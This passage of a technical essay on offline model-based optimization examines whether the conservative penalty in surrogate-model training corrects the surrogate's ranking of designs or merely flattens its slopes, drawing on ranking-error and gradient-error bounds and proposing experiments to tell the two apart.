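So a flexible surrogate can form a peak, which the straight line can't, but it puts the peak at x = 1.10 when the true peak is at 1.5. The calculation uses only the positions of the data, their scores, α and the length of the climbs, so the surrogate's peak would be at 1.10 whether the true score rose to x = 10 or fell sharply just beyond x = 1. In this example the penalty creates a safe stopping place just past the best known design. To find a distant true peak, the network would need evidence from other data points, which the penalty doesn't supply.

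Beckham and Pal found something similar in two dimensions. They drew the surrogate's gradient as arrows over their spiral dataset, in which scores rise towards the centre. The arrows pointed to the centre with α = 0 and to the nearest part of the spiral with α = 50. The heavily penalised network still had slopes, but they led back to the data instead of towards higher scores.

The remedy was to split the two jobs between separate networks. One learns where designs are likely to lie, and the other predicts the score by ordinary regression. The search follows a weighted sum of their gradients plus random noise. With a modest weight on the score, most of the resulting designs lay on the part of the spiral closest to the centre. The searches ran for 50,000 steps from random starting points, so the result is better evidence of where the surrogate's peaks lie than of what happens in 50 steps from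 a good design.

### What matters is the order near the optimum

A search only needs the surrogate to rank better designs above worse ones, so lowering predictions at the ascent endpoints does not help in itself. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*. They call a design near-optimal if its true score is within ε of the best possible, and define ranking error as the probability that the surrogate scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random worse one.

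Applying that measure to the two example surrogates, with ε = 0.25 and designs between 0 and 3, gives:

| True score | Straight line, with or without the penalty | Parabola with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| rises to 1.5, then falls | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| keeps rising | 0 | 1 |

The penalty reduced the line's slope to a third without changing the order of any two designs, so the ranking error did not change. Bending the surrogate does change the order, which more than halves the ranking error if the true score falls beyond 1.5 but makes it as large as possible if the score keeps rising.

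The same measure shows why accurate values can be beside the point. Lyu and colleagues prove that the ranking error is at most

(4/γ²) · (mean squared error on near-optimal designs + mean squared error on the others)

where γ is a lower limit on the difference in true score between a near-optimal design and a worse one. If the surrogate puts such a pair in the wrong order, its two errors must add up to at least γ, so at least one of them is γ/2 or more. But the converse fails, since large errors need not disturb the order. A conservative penalty that lowered all unmeasured designs by the same amount, for example, would only move them down relative to the measured ones.

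Lyu and colleagues conclude that training on rankings is provably better than regression under certain conditions. But the proof compares two upper bounds, and the bound for regression is loose. Where true scores vary continuously, designs just inside and just outside the near-optimal set have almost equal scores, so γ is close to 0 and the bound becomes too large to be useful. A large upper bound doesn't show that regression's actual ranking error is large.

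Their bound for ranking also contains a term that grows with the average distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. This term reflects a limit on any offline method, as the two cases in the table illustrate. When the score peaks at 1.5, the near-optimal designs lie on average 0.5 from the nearest data point, and caution helped. When the score keeps rising, they lie almost 1.9 away, and caution did great harm. Lyu and colleagues observed a similar pattern on Branin, a standard test function of two variables. They trained three surrogates on the worst 60 per cent of designs, and the ranking error of all three grew with distance from the data. Even without a conservative penalty, the surrogate trained by ordinary regression came out "smoothed and flattened" and missed one of the three peaks.

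#### The penalty as a guess about order

Ranking methods train on pairs of measured designs. Lyu and colleagues use the loss

max(0, 0.4 − (f̂(x₁) − f̂(x₂)))

where x₁ has the higher measured score. The conservative penalty also works on pairs. For each climb it adds α(f̂(x(T)) − f̂(x(0))) to the loss, which falls when the starting design gains on the endpoint. It treats the starting design as though it were known to be better, but nobody has measured the endpoint.

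The penalty usually improves the surrogate's ranking of designs if most gradient ascent runs lead to broken designs, but it teaches the surrogate the wrong ranking if most lead to better ones. In that second case, the gap limit only restrains how strongly the penalty does so.

Tan and colleagues compared 22 methods, and their results are consistent with this. The conservative model beat plain ascent on both robot tasks, by 0.916 to 0.273 on Ant and by 0.949 to 0.853 on D'Kitty. It trailed on Superconductor, by 0.460 to 0.510, and the difference between the two methods was within the noise on the two DNA tasks. Plain ascent fails badly on the robot tasks but seldom on the others.

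#### A correct order is not enough for a short search

The ranking theory assumes that the search finds the surrogate's highest point. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a real search depends on its path, and that poor smoothness or unstable gradients can make it fail even when the global order is right. They leave this, along with conservative strategies, to future work. The search on a conservative model runs for only 50 steps, so a surrogate that ranked every design correctly but had almost no slope would leave the designs nearly where they started.

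Qian and colleagues deal with the path directly. For convex minimisation, they prove that projected gradient descent on a learned function ends within

(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

of the true minimum. Here G is the steepest true slope, D is the width of the search region, and ζ is the largest error in the learned gradient at any point the search visits. Errors in the predicted values do not appear at all. The result carries over to maximising a function with a single rounded peak, but not to a landscape with many peaks.

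By this standard, the penalty has mixed effects in the straight-line example. The true slope is 1 before the peak and −1 after it. The penalty raises the line's gradient error from 0 to 2/3 before the peak and lowers it from 2 to 4/3 after it. Flattening the surrogate completely gives no useful guarantee, because its gradient error can then be as large as G, and at that size the bound exceeds GD, the largest score difference possible in the region.

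The measure slightly understates the quality of a flattened model, because a gradient that is a third too short or too long still points in the right direction, and changing the step size can correct for its length. Changing the step size can't correct a wrong direction, so the two-limb example is better evidence for the penalty than the straight line.

### Tests that would tell the two apart

Several experiments give different results depending on whether the penalty corrects the surrogate or shrinks all its slopes equally.

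| Test | If the penalty only flattens | If the penalty corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Plot true scores against the distance moved, well past 50 steps | scores fall at the same distance as under plain ascent | designs settle and scores level off |
| Stop plain ascent at the distance the conservative search moves | it does as well | it does worse |
| Measure how well the surrogate orders better designs held out of training | no change | the order improves |
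| Search with a method that only compares predictions | it finds the same designs | it finds better ones |
| Replace the climbs in training with a direct slope penalty | it does as well | it does worse |

#### True scores along the climb

Plotting against distance matters because gradient ascent takes more steps to travel equally far on a flattened surrogate. In the straight-line example, plain and penalised ascent both score 1.33 after moving 0.67, so their curves would coincide in a plot against distance, but the penalised search would look far more stable in a plot against steps.

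The 2021 plots on Hopper suggest that the penalty corrects the model, since ascent on the conservative model settled at a higher true score than plain ascent reached at any number of steps. But the score eventually declined in the 500-step workshop runs, as we would expect if the penalty only flattened the model.

#### Plain ascent over a matched distance

The most direct test compares the two searches at equal distances, and it requires no true scores to set up. A researcher records how far each design moves in the conservative search, then runs plain ascent from the same designs and stops each one after it has moved the same distance. A cruder version tunes the step size of plain ascent on true scores to give it the best possible chance. If the conservative model still leads to better designs, a smaller step can't explain its advantage.

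The ranking experiments of Tan and colleagues come close to this test, though they weren't designed for it. Replacing squared error with the ranking loss ListNet in the plain-ascent baseline raised the best score on Ant only from 0.273 to 0.280. Their own method also uses ListNet and gradient ascent, but it scored 0.949. It differs in how it builds its training lists and rescales its outputs, and its search takes 200 steps with a step size of 0.001.

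If the code follows the printed update, ηT is 0.2 for this search, against about 19 for a conservative model on Ant. The surrogate's slope would have to be about 15 for this search to move as far as a search on the conservative model typically can. The search did move, though, because its result scores higher than the best training design, which scores 0.565. A short climb on a surrogate with no conservative penalty can apparently find very good Ant designs. This suggests that the plain surrogate's slopes near the data are useful and that the damage comes from following them too far.

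This is only suggestive, because the loss and the search changed together. A clean test would train one network by regression and another with the penalty, then run the search on each at a range of step sizes.

#### The order of held-out better designs

Shrinking all of a surrogate's slopes by the same factor leaves the order of its predictions unchanged, so this flattening can't improve a measure of order. To measure order, Tan and colleagues take the k designs with the highest predictions, compute the share that are truly among the best k, and average this share over all values of k. A random order scores about 0.5 and a perfect one about 1.

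Their test on held-out designs applied this measure to five kinds of surrogate, including the conservative model and the one used for plain ascent. Outside the two tasks where a surrogate's ordering of designs best predicted the final score, the correlations were weak, at 0.257 on Ant, 0.101 on Superconductor and −0.087 on TF Bind 10. With 40 trained surrogates, even the Ant correlation could be due to chance. For D'Kitty, their table gives 0.503, but their text gives 0.64 for what appears to be the same comparison.

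These correlations pool all five methods, so they don't show whether the conservative penalty improves how the surrogate ranks designs. That requires comparing the conservative model with a plain surrogate on each task. The weak result on Ant is also a reason for caution, because the penalty helps most there. The held-out robots are real designs from the dataset, but the penalty may help mostly on the broken designs that gradient ascent reaches. A surrogate trained with the penalty could learn to rank those broken designs last without ranking the held-out robots any better.

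A better test set would mix the withheld designs with endpoints of plain gradient ascent, scored in the simulator. If the penalty corrects the surrogate, the surrogate should rank the endpoints that score poorly in the simulator below the good withheld designs, while keeping the good designs in the same order.

#### Undoing the flattening

Ranking methods also suggest a way to check for flattening that takes little compute. A ranking loss fixes the order of the predictions but not their scale, so both Tan and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues rescale each trained surrogate before the search, subtracting the mean of its predictions on the training data and dividing by their standard deviation.

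Rescaling the predictions to match the measured scores would undo a uniform flattening. In the straight-line example, the penalty cuts the spread of the predictions on the data to a third, and rescaling restores the slope to 1. The search then ends at x = 3 with a true score of 0, as if there had been no penalty. Rescaling also makes the parabola steeper, but its peak stays at x = 1.10, so a long search still ends there.

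Checking the spread of predictions on the data can miss flattening in a large network. Such a network can fit the data almost exactly and still be nearly flat around each data point, with steep changes in between. Its predictions on the data would then have a normal spread, and rescaling them would do nothing, even though a search that starts at a data point would hardly move. These plateaus would produce medians like those Yang and colleagues report, which almost equal the best training score on several tasks. Matching the distance moved would still detect the plateaus.

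#### A search that ignores slopes

The hardware experiments are the best existing evidence that the penalty corrects the model. The firefly search compares predictions and never uses their slopes, so the penalty's gain over a plain surrogate on eight of nine applications must have come from changing how the model ranks the designs.

#### A slope penalty without the climbs

A researcher could also skip the gradient ascent during training and add (αηT/2) · mean‖∇f̂(x)‖² to the regression loss. This replaces 50 ascent steps with one extra gradient calculation per batch, though training must then differentiate through that gradient. For a fair comparison, the researcher would adjust the penalty's weight until gradient ascent moves designs the same average distance on both surrogates.

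If directly penalizing the surrogate's slopes at the data points worked as well as penalizing the designs that gradient ascent reaches, the search for overestimated designs would only be smoothing the network with extra computation. If the search clearly did better, that would show that it finds errors away from the data that those slopes don't reveal. Hopper would be a good task for this test because the original method gained most there, and Superconductor would show whether the direct penalty has the same drawbacks.
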